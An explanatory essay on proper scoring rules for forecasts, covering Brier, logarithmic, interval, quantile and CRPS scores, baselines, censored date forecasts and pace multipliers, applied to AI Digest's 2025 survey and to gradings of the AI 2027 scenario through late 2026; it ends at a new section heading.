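The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The penalty she should expect is

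p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is zero only if she states her true belief. If she believes 30% but says 10%, her expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

The logarithmic score is −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't. Suppose the event has probability p and the forecast gives it q. Raising q slightly reduces the expected penalty from cases where the event happens at a rate of p/q, and increases the expected penalty from the other cases at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q). These rates are equal only when q = p, which is where the total expected penalty is lowest.

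This score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The two rules can rank forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 1%, while another gave all ten 65%. The first has the better mean Brier score (0.098 against 0.123), but the second has the better mean logarithmic score (0.43 against 0.47). A reviewer who picks the rule after seeing the answers can therefore pick the winner. The Brier score suits a headline figure because a single bad miss has a limited effect on the mean. The logarithmic score is better for weighing evidence because the difference between two forecasters'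 totals is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcomes favour one over the other.

### The survey's risk questions

Three of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings in AI Digest's 2025 survey counted. Epoch AI gives the median probabilities and outcomes, from which the scores follow:

| Rating to be reached by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
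| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, medium or higher | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, high or higher | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy, medium or higher | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Mean | | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | | 0.2500 | 0.69 |

The median forecaster got two out of three questions right but did slightly worse than a coin flip on both proper scores. The median probabilities for the actual outcomes multiply to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65 = 11.7%, compared with 12.5% for three coin flips, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 to 1 in favour of the coin.

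The median forecast on the void fourth question, about persuasion, was 40%. The mean Brier score would have fallen to 0.233 if the answer had been no and risen to 0.283 if it had been yes. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25, so the answer would have determined whether the forecasters did better or worse than chance.

The ruling on the chemical and biological question mattered more. If Binksmith and colleagues had voided that question too, as they first planned, the mean score over the remaining two questions would have been 0.141, which is very good. A reviewer with so few questions should publish the score under each defensible ruling.

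These are also scores for the median forecast, not for the typical forecaster. Metaculus notes that its combined forecast beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it, because combining forecasts cancels out some of the noise.

### Scoring a range

The interval score handles credible intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

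(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the true value, if it falls outside)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 for each unit that the actual figure falls outside the interval. Here are three possible 80% intervals for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in billions of dollars. The actual figure was 30.4.

| Interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Score | Score if revenue had been 16 |
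| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 to 18 | 4 | 124 | 128 | 4 |
| 10 to 25 | 15 | 54 | 69 | 15 |
| 5 to 50 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Raising the upper end by $1 billion adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 10 if revenue is above the new upper end. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance of revenue exceeding the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

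Checking how often intervals contain the truth, and how wide they are, can't fully replace an interval score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for producing 95% intervals. All three contained the truth about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, averaging 3.79 wide, had an interval score of 10.64, which was worse than the 9.55 of a method averaging 4.00 wide. Its average was narrow partly because it shrank the interval to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain.

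### Quantiles and full distributions

Some forecasters give percentiles instead of an interval with equal tails, as Ajeya Cotra did for revenue at the end of 2026 ($60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion for the 20th, 50th and 80th). Quantile loss scores each of these separately. For a forecast q at level a (0.2 for the 20th percentile) and a true value y, the penalty is

- a × (y − q) if the true value is at or above the forecast
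- (1 − a) × (q − y) if it is below

If the answer turned out to be $150 billion, Cotra's penalties would be 0.2 × 90 = 18, 0.5 × 40 = 20 and 0.2 × 150 = 30. Each billion dollars by which an 80th percentile is too low adds 0.8 to the penalty, four times as much as each billion by which it is too high. Forecasters therefore do best to put it where they think the answer is four times as likely to be below it as above it, which is the definition of an 80th percentile.

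The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers a whole distribution. Imagine asking "Will revenue be at most x?" for every possible x. The CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores on all these questions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the value will be at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it really was and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gave a 25% chance to revenue of $10 billion, 50% to $16 billion and 25% to $40 billion. With an actual figure of $30.4 billion, the calculation has three pieces:

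| Values of x, in billions | Stated probability of at most x | Correct answer | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 16 | 25% | No | 0.25² × 6 = 0.4 |
| 16 to 30.4 | 75% | No | 0.75² × 14.4 = 8.1 |
| 30.4 to 40 | 75% | Yes | 0.25² × 9.6 = 0.6 |

The total is about 9.1. A point forecast of $16 billion would score 14.4, its absolute error. The two forecasts have the same median, but the first scores better because it gave some probability to much higher revenue. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so it can be used to compare people who give distributions with people who give one number.

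The logarithmic score also works for distributions, but it uses only the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes two people forecasting the number of goals in a football match. Both assign the same probability to the actual number, but one also puts a lot of weight on numbers far from it. Their logarithmic scores are identical, while the CRPS gives that second forecaster a worse score. The CRPS is usually the better choice for AI revenue or benchmark scores, where a near miss is better than a distant one.

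### The survey's numbers on two scales

Before computing any of these for a quantity, the reviewer has to choose the scale on which to measure distance. Here are the survey's seven numerical questions, with Epoch AI's medians and outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Plain error | Error on a relative scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | Factor of 1.03 |
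| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 0.55 in log-odds |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 1.03 in log-odds |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 0.57 in log-odds |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 0.03 in log-odds |
| Combined annualised revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low | Factor of 1.9 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high | 1.18 in log-odds |

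The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 67% is as large as a rise from 80% to 89%, because both double that ratio. In percentage points, the first rise is almost twice as large.

The OSWorld forecast missed by nearly twice as many percentage points as the SWE-bench forecast, but the two were about equally wrong in log-odds. The median forecaster expected 7.3 solved SWE-bench problems for each unsolved one, and the actual figure was 4.2. For OSWorld, the forecast was 1.5 and the outcome was 2.6. Both were off by a factor of roughly 1.75, in opposite directions.

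The result for the poll question changes even more. Its forecast was more than three times the true value and was the worst of the percentage forecasts in log-odds, even though it missed by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 20 for Cybench.

Log-odds have their own weakness, because they assume a score of 100% is possible. If faulty problems cap SWE-bench Verified at 95%, the error on that question rises from 0.55 to 0.78. If they cap it at 90%, the error rises to 1.60, far larger than the error on Cybench, because the forecast of 88% is then close to the highest possible score.

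Revenue forecasts are best scored by the ratio of forecast to actual revenue. Companies and forecasters both think about growth in multiples, and a miss of $14.4 billion would hardly matter if actual revenue were $300 billion. Scoring by the dollar difference also caps the error only for low forecasts. With actual revenue of $30.4 billion, even a forecast of zero misses by just $30.4 billion, while a high forecast can miss by any amount. Under a ratio, forecasts of $16 billion and $58 billion are equally wrong because each is off by a factor of about 1.9.

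None of these scales is the correct one, so the reviewer should fix them in advance, along with any ceiling. Reasonable choices are log-odds for percentages and the logarithm of the ratio for money and other quantities that grow by multiples. Forecasters still have an incentive to report a median or any other percentile honestly on these scales. Gneiting and Raftery prove that quantile scores remain proper under an increasing transformation of the scale, such as a logarithm.

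The same is not true of averages, so the instructions should say which single number to give. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecast-scoring package scoringrules, explains that absolute error rewards stating the median and squared error rewards stating the mean. For the distribution in the CRPS example, the median is $16 billion and the mean is $20.5 billion, so forecasters need to know which error will be used before they can choose between them.

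### Baselines and skill scores

A mean Brier score of 0.2575 is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the questions were. It would be terrible on questions about whether the sun will rise, but perhaps quite good on questions that nobody could have known much about. Reviewers therefore compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule that needs no expertise. For AI trends, the obvious baselines are to predict no change or a continuation of the recent trend. Weather forecasters use historical records as a baseline, such as past temperatures in Seattle on 4 July.

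Metaculus uses chance as its baseline, which means 50% on a yes/no question and equal probability for every value in the allowed range on a numerical one. The numerical baseline gets easier to beat as the range gets wider. For example, if a question about FrontierMath allows any score from 0% to 100%, the baseline gives scores below 20% the same probability as scores from 30% to 50%, although o3 had already been reported at about 25%.

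A skill score expresses the comparison as a single number. For penalties with a perfect score of zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean penalty) / (baseline's mean penalty)

A skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that only match the baseline, and negative for worse ones. On the three risk questions, the survey's median forecasts have a skill of 1 − 0.2575/0.25 = −0.03 compared with a coin flip. Compared with a baseline that gives every rating a 10% chance of rising, their skill is 1 − 0.2575/0.81 = 0.68. Readers can therefore learn very little from a skill score unless they know the baseline.

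Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. On a single question with that 10% baseline, the baseline's penalty is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing by these penalties gives an error 81 times as much weight when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the chance is 30% would therefore get the best expected skill score by forecasting about 0.5%. The problem shrinks as the number of independent questions grows, but reviews of AI forecasts rarely have many.

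It also disappears if the baseline's penalty is the same whatever happens, as it is for a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question. For any other baseline, the reviewer can subtract the baseline's penalty from the forecaster's instead of dividing by it. This doesn't change the forecaster's incentives, because the forecaster can't affect the baseline's penalty.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

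Epoch AI counts 380 respondents for the survey's RE-Bench question but only 317 for revenue. A simple average over answered questions would give an advantage to those who skipped revenue, because the median forecast on that question was off by almost a factor of two.

The safest solution is to compare people only on questions that they all answered. If that leaves too few, a relative score can help. Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100, with higher being better. Suppose three people gave OpenAI's chemical and biological rating a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of reaching "high", which it did:

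| Forecast | Logarithmic penalty | Peer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.51 | +124 |
| 30% | 1.20 | +20 |
| 10% | 2.30 | −145 |

The person who said 30% gets a good score, despite having thought the event unlikely, because the others did worse on average. (The scores add up to zero except for rounding.) Comparing forecasters with each other adjusts for hard questions, but it also makes each score depend on who else answered. The same 30% would have scored badly among people who mostly said 60%.

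A relative score doesn't show whether everyone did well or badly either. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, compared with 20 points a year earlier. The bots had nearly caught up, but the figures would look the same if both teams had forecast poorly.

The reviewer also has to decide how to score an unanswered question. Metaculus tournaments add up Peer scores and count a missing answer as zero, which gives good forecasters a reason to answer everything. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one bot came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, and also 37th of the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was in that smaller group, so its place in the top 7% reflects other entrants' low participation more than its own accuracy.

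An older Metaculus system had the opposite fault. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports complaints that on many questions people gained points even if they were as wrong as possible. The rule was proper, since people still did best by entering their true beliefs. But anyone trying to collect points would forecast on every such question, even if they knew nothing about it.

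If forecasters have answered enough of the same questions, a statistical model can estimate both how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI models and human forecasters, does something similar. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench's results as a "difficulty-adjusted" version of the Brier score, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

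Comparing scores for forecasts made on different dates takes as much care as comparing scores on different questions. In February 2025, eight forecasters on Metaculus' copy of the survey together gave OpenAI an 85% chance of reaching "medium" on cybersecurity. Their Brier score of 0.02 is much better than the survey median's 0.16, but the survey had closed in January, so they had access to later news. Within the survey itself, o3's announcement affected the rankings. The AI Futures Project reports that two of its staff, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th and 41st out of 413. Vollmer answered after the announcement and Kokotajlo before it, and each ranked eighth among the people who answered in the same period as he did.

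### Forecasts of a date that has not arrived

Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen, and often it hasn't happened by the checkpoint. Scoring only the events that have occurred would favour people who predict early dates.

The simplest approach is to ask for the probability that the event will happen by the checkpoint and score it with the Brier rule. If one person gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%, and it hasn't arrived by then, they score 0.25 and 0.01. The evidence favours the second person by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Metaculus handles date questions similarly. If the event's date falls beyond the end of the allowed range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster had placed there.

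Statisticians call this situation right-censoring. It arises, for example, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) give a general solution, which is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the observation and then apply an ordinary proper score. For the logarithmic score, the penalty for an event that hasn't happened by time c is −ln(1 − F(c)), where F(c) is the stated probability that it would happen by then. For the CRPS, the penalty is the sum of F(x)² over the time that has passed. A point forecast of 2026 then gets a penalty of one year for every year the event is late, while a point forecast beyond the checkpoint gets no penalty.

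Their approach also works with a single percentile. AI Digest's survey asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents said 2030 or earlier. With a checkpoint at the end of 2032, the quantile loss treats any forecast later than 2032 as 2032:

| Respondent's median (end of year) | Penalty if it arrives at the end of 2029 | Penalty if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2032 |
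| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2040 | 1.5 | 0 |

Using the full forecast when the event has happened, but cutting it off when it hasn't, encourages respondents to move late forecasts towards the checkpoint. Under this mixed rule, the respondent who said 2040 would get 5.5 in the middle column. She could reduce this to 1.5 by saying 2032 instead, and would still score 0 in the last column. Jonkers and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar faults in scores already in use, including one variant of the CRPS.

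Cutting off a forecast at a fixed horizon loses information, because at a 2032 checkpoint nobody can tell whether an event will happen in 2040, in 2100 or never. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares invented forecasters, including some who honestly report what they know but differ in how much they know. A proper score favours the better-informed of these on average, but only for what they said about the period before the horizon.

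The reviewer must also choose the checkpoint without looking at the outcome. The methods of Jonkers and colleagues assume that the cut-off date carries no information about when the event will happen. A reviewer who publishes a scorecard because a milestone has just been reached breaks that assumption and biases the scores in favour of the optimists.

Scoring is also harder when people can revise their forecasts. Metaculus averages a person's score over the whole life of a question, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as a yes. If the average stopped at the landing, forecasters could game it by forecasting nearly 100% at first, when only a yes could end the question, and lowering their forecast near the deadline. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early landing and the scheduled closing date as zero. This gives each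 day of forecasting the same weight whatever happens, though someone who correctly predicted the landing may be annoyed by the small score.

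## Measuring how fast reality moved against the forecast

A scenario such as AI 2027 describes a path as well as an end point, so a reviewer can measure how fast the world is moving along that path. The measure is a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast described. A multiplier of 1x means progress matches the forecast's pace, and 0.5x means events are taking twice as long as forecast.

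For a single quantity, the reviewer looks up today's value, finds the date on which the forecast reached that value, and compares the two intervals:

pace = (time the forecast took to reach today's value) / (time that has actually passed)

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at 2/6, or about a third, of the forecast pace.

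Eli Lifland mentions in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the authors' own figure was 44%. The difference may only reflect how they read the dates. June ran from day 59 to day 88 after publication and October from day 181 to day 211, so the pace could be anywhere from 28% to 49%.

Valuations also move in jumps, because they change when investors buy shares. A reviewer who waited until the end of December and found the same $500 billion would have calculated a pace of 22%, or two months divided by nine. A few months later, Lifland called valuations "about on trend", since the scenario forecast $1 trillion for April 2026 and the leading companies were valued at about that in private markets. A reader who trusted only official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion.

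Often the forecast gives only a starting value and a target, and the reviewer has to assume a path between them. AI Futures Project says AI 2027 predicted a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and that the best actual score was 74.5%. Assuming a straight line, the gain was 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or 19% of the forecast pace. But a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, points out that the highest score on the public leaderboard when AI 2027 was published was 65.4%. From that starting value, the gain was 9.1 of 19.6 points, or 46% of the forecast pace.

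### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions, using data up to the end of 2025. They concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure depends on how they averaged:

| Method | Pace |
| --- | --- |
| Average within each category, then across categories | 58–66% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
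| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |

The individual averages are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 1x, the other eight must have averaged 0.53x for the overall mean to be 0.75x.

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because, they say, most of their uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive comes from what a given amount of computing can achieve, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason not to let computing count for almost half the grade, but it doesn't show that the remaining categories deserve equal weight. Averaging also obscures differences within a category. Revenue and valuation shared one that averaged 80%, but valuation was well behind the forecast at 44%, so revenue must have been ahead of it at about 116%. Forecasters can prevent arguments about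 weights by publishing the weights with the forecast.

The coding time horizon got two grades because the authors had drawn the wrong curve on a graph they shared in 2025. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. The intended curve is a central path among those in their April 2025 model that reach a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, the same month as in the scenario.

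Comparing outcomes with the published curve is the fairer test of the forecast, because readers saw that curve and could argue with it, but comparing them with the intended curve is a better test of the underlying model. A reviewer should report both results. A forecaster who finds that the published curve doesn't match the intended one should announce the error before the data come in, if possible.

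The choice of curve matters even more for the end of 2026. On the 2025 model's central curve, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by then. On a curve from the newer model, adjusted to match AI 2027's speed, it reaches about a year. One reader asked which of these was the prediction. A horizon of two months would be far ahead of the first curve and well behind the second.

Revenue has a similar problem. The February grading puts the leading company's annualised revenue in 2026 at $55 billion, the Manifold question on the scenario used $45 billion, and MIT Technology Review used $35 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Some of the gap may be the difference between a year's total and an annualised figure, but each number leads to a different estimate of the pace.

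### When the starting estimate changes

The worst grade in February was for uplift, which here means the speedup that AI gives to research on AI software. Second Thoughts originally reported uplift at 17% of the predicted value, and argued that it was the most important part of the forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that this was a misreading. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. After seeing the trial, they lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. According to Kokotajlo, uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point. (Lifland's reply describes progress as "17% slower", but also calls the number "so low", which makes sense only if it means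 17% as fast.)

Correcting the starting estimate can greatly change the measured pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster estimates in April that AI makes research 1.20 times as fast, and predicts 1.40 by the end of the year. She then learns that the April figure was really 1.05, and estimates 1.25 for December. Uplift has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.20 if she measures from her original April estimate, a pace of 25%, but the full 0.20 if she measures from the corrected one, a pace of 100%.

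Neither the 25% figure nor the 100% figure alone gives a sensible date for later milestones. Suppose uplift was forecast to reach a higher level 20 months after April. At 25% of the forecast pace, it would take 80 months. At 100%, it would arrive on time, which is impossible unless growth speeds up. If uplift keeps rising at the predicted rate from its lower starting point, it will stay about seven months behind and reach that level after 27 months. In this situation, the reviewer should report the delay in months and the growth rate separately.

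The authors said their method "arguably" graded AI 2027 "unfairly harshly." It was harsh on their growth prediction, but the forecast also predicted a level, and that level was wrong.

Nobody can observe uplift directly, so even the corrected numbers are guesses. In August 2026, AI Futures Project listed estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo's median was 2x. If speedup means only the part above 1, that is 25 times as much speedup as 1.04x.

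### The revised grades

In July 2026 the authors added a note to the February grading, saying that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. Their full update in August gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them.

They had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and they skipped the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data. They split uplift into separate estimates for public models and companies' internal models. Removing old predictions is reasonable when measuring the current pace of progress. But the dropped benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, which had done badly, while the dropped computing predictions had mostly done well. The headline figures therefore don't show how much of the rise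 from 65% to 75% came from faster progress. Grading the new list with the December data would have shown this.

By August the largest error was in public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. The authors' chosen survey showed no increase, but they thought AI had clearly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. A better measure might well show an increase, but a forecaster who changes measures after a miss should leave the miss on the record. The argument for excluding salience from the multiplier altogether is stronger. Salience is a fair test of the scenario, but public attention doesn't make AI improve faster or slower, so measuring it doesn't help predict when a technical milestone will arrive.

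Some predictions have no pace to measure. The scenario has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026 and putting much more effort into acquiring computing power. The authors judged that this had probably not happened, and called the mid-2026 section "more of a miss" than the one before it. A merger that hasn't happened by its date can only be scored "no" or "not yet", and averaging that with growth rates would be meaningless. The authors also thought the leading companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario gives OpenBrain. They considered the scenario's estimate that China's best models were about six months behind "basically right", since the actual gap was about seven months.

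### "One month late"

The outside review from October 2025 was much more favourable than the authors' own grading. It concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified against a forecast of 85%, and 62% on computer tasks against a forecast of 65%.

A month is a long delay for a forecast made only four or five months ahead. If "August" means the start of the month, the forecast time was four months and the actual time was six, a pace of 67%. If it means the end, the forecast time was five months and the pace was 83%. Both figures overstate the pace, because neither score had quite reached its target. The reviewer agreed when commenters raised the point, and estimated that a 25% longer wait would move the scenario's most dramatic events from January to June 2027.

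The 82% also needs a caveat, because Claude got it by making several attempts in parallel. AI Digest's survey excluded such results, so by its rules the 85% target was still unmet at the end of December. One commenter counted parallel attempts and still found progress slow. The scenario implied a gain of 15 points in five months, but the actual gain was 12 points in six months, or 67% of the implied pace.

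For computer tasks, the review compared a forecast about OSWorld with a score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. A commenter estimated that the best score on the original was about 55.6%, which would mean progress was 46% slower than predicted. The commenter later withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower, because the new version isn't easier for every system. On 3 October another system scored 70% on OSWorld-Verified, passing the 65% target about a month late. It is unknown whether any system had reached the target on the original test.

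### Counting predictions instead

Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs an independent tracker that gives each of the scenario's predictions a status. About a year after publication it covered 53 predictions: 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Haus reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track.

This percentage is not comparable with a pace of 65%, though the numbers look similar, because a prediction counts as "behind" whether it is a week late or two years late. The percentage also depends on the denominator. Leaving out the nine untestable predictions raises it to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. "Emerging" could mean that a prediction is about to come true or that someone has found one early sign of it.

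A list of separate statuses shows patterns that an average hides. Haus found that most capability predictions were running late, while several about security risks were early. For instance, the scenario gives a model advanced hacking skills in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

The pattern had changed by December 2026. The tracker had grown to 66 hypotheses, and until a few weeks earlier Haus had put overall progress at about 70% of the scenario's projections. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review found AI 2027 largely correct on coding, hacking, revenue, data centre spending and power use. The predictions about society were less accurate. The stock market had not risen 30%, and no crowd of 10,000 had protested against AI in Washington. Kokotajlo said core capabilities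 were now ahead of schedule.

The authors' February review of their prose predictions had also been generous, rating most of them as on pace. They admitted that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it and "an easy one". A reader of AI Futures Project noticed that many of the passages graded as correct describe Agent-1, a model that, according to the authors' graph, can handle tasks of between a week and a month. No such model existed at the end of 2025. The grades therefore applied to the descriptions of Agent-1's behaviour and the company around it, but not to its most important ability.

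### Whose forecast was it?

AI 2027 depicts faster progress than its authors expected. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. This caveat predates any slow results, since Scott Alexander had already called the story something like "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch.

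A scenario made by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event will tend to be too fast. Suppose a project has ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of taking two months, a 30% chance of taking four and a 20% chance of taking eight. Two months is the most likely time for every step, so the scenario finishes in 20 months. But the average step takes 3.8 months, so the average project takes 38. The chance that every step takes two months is about one in a thousand. Someone who knew these probabilities exactly and published the 20-month scenario should expect a pace of about 0.53x.

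Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* made this argument in general terms. Lifland replied that the team had not followed the procedure strictly. They had partly picked what felt most likely at each point and partly tried to keep the whole story plausible, including some individually unlikely breakthroughs.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians roughly indicate the pace they should have expected. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) had moved from 2027 to 2028. The middle of 2027 is 27 months from April 2025 and the middle of 2028 is 39, which implies a pace of 69%. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario, which implies a pace between 34% and 40%. A grade of 65% is therefore close to the pace Kokotajlo's median implied and much higher than the pace Lifland's implied.

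This assumes the authors expected delays to be spread evenly, but they may have expected 2025 to go roughly as written and later steps to take longer. Critics noted that the 2025 predictions had not seemed especially bold, and the authors say their own timelines lengthened during that year, which suggests the slow start did surprise them. The 65% is a fair grade for the scenario, but a reviewer would need the authors' medians for each quantity in 2025 to grade the authors themselves.

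### Shifting the later dates

The authors also use the multiplier to update their forecasts. They write a detailed scenario, wait, measure the pace, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match. In August 2026 they gave the calculation for "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.6

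Here 2025.25 is the start of April 2025, when the scenario begins, and 2027 is the start of that year. The result is about August 2027. Applying the same formula to the scenario's "takeoff", in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, gives these dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
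| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |

Using the median of the individual predictions instead of the 65% headline moves the start forward by seven months and the end by almost a year. The end moves more because the formula stretches every interval by the same factor.

A constant multiplier is a reasonable first guess if whatever slowed the early part of the forecast will also slow the later part. The forecasters don't fully accept that assumption. In February they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and the takeoff window in their model moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo moved his forecast for Automated Coder only one month earlier to account for the 75% figure, partly because his other methods gave similar dates.

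The bigger difficulty is that the scenario's later events depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If the loop starts late, everything after it is delayed, but once started it need not run at 65% or 75% of the forecast speed. It might also never start. One commenter on the October 2025 review found the scenario unremarkable until the start of 2027, but disagreed with it about Agent-2, the model that nearly automates AI research. Evidence that 2025 went at 80% of the forecast pace can't settle that disagreement, because the commenter's expectations for 2025 were much the same as the scenario's.

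The blog Second Thoughts made a similar point. It originally said that the rival views "do not diverge" until very capable AI arrives, but softened this to "do not diverge much" after Lifland objected that there would be plenty of earlier evidence for anyone who looked carefully. Uplift measures the feedback loop itself, so it is the obvious place to look for that evidence.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to estimate that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which took 24 months to get that far. Only 19 months had passed, so reality was moving at 24/19, or 1.26 times, the scenario's pace. (Overall progress is a broader measure than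 the software uplift graded at 17% in February, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.) Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the probability of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The August projection lasted less than three months before the authors replaced it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they were right to do so. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for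 "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. At the low end of that range, AI's contribution would be at most 1.3x, well short of the 1.7x behind the claim of a five-month lead.

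## What a handful of related questions can show about calibration

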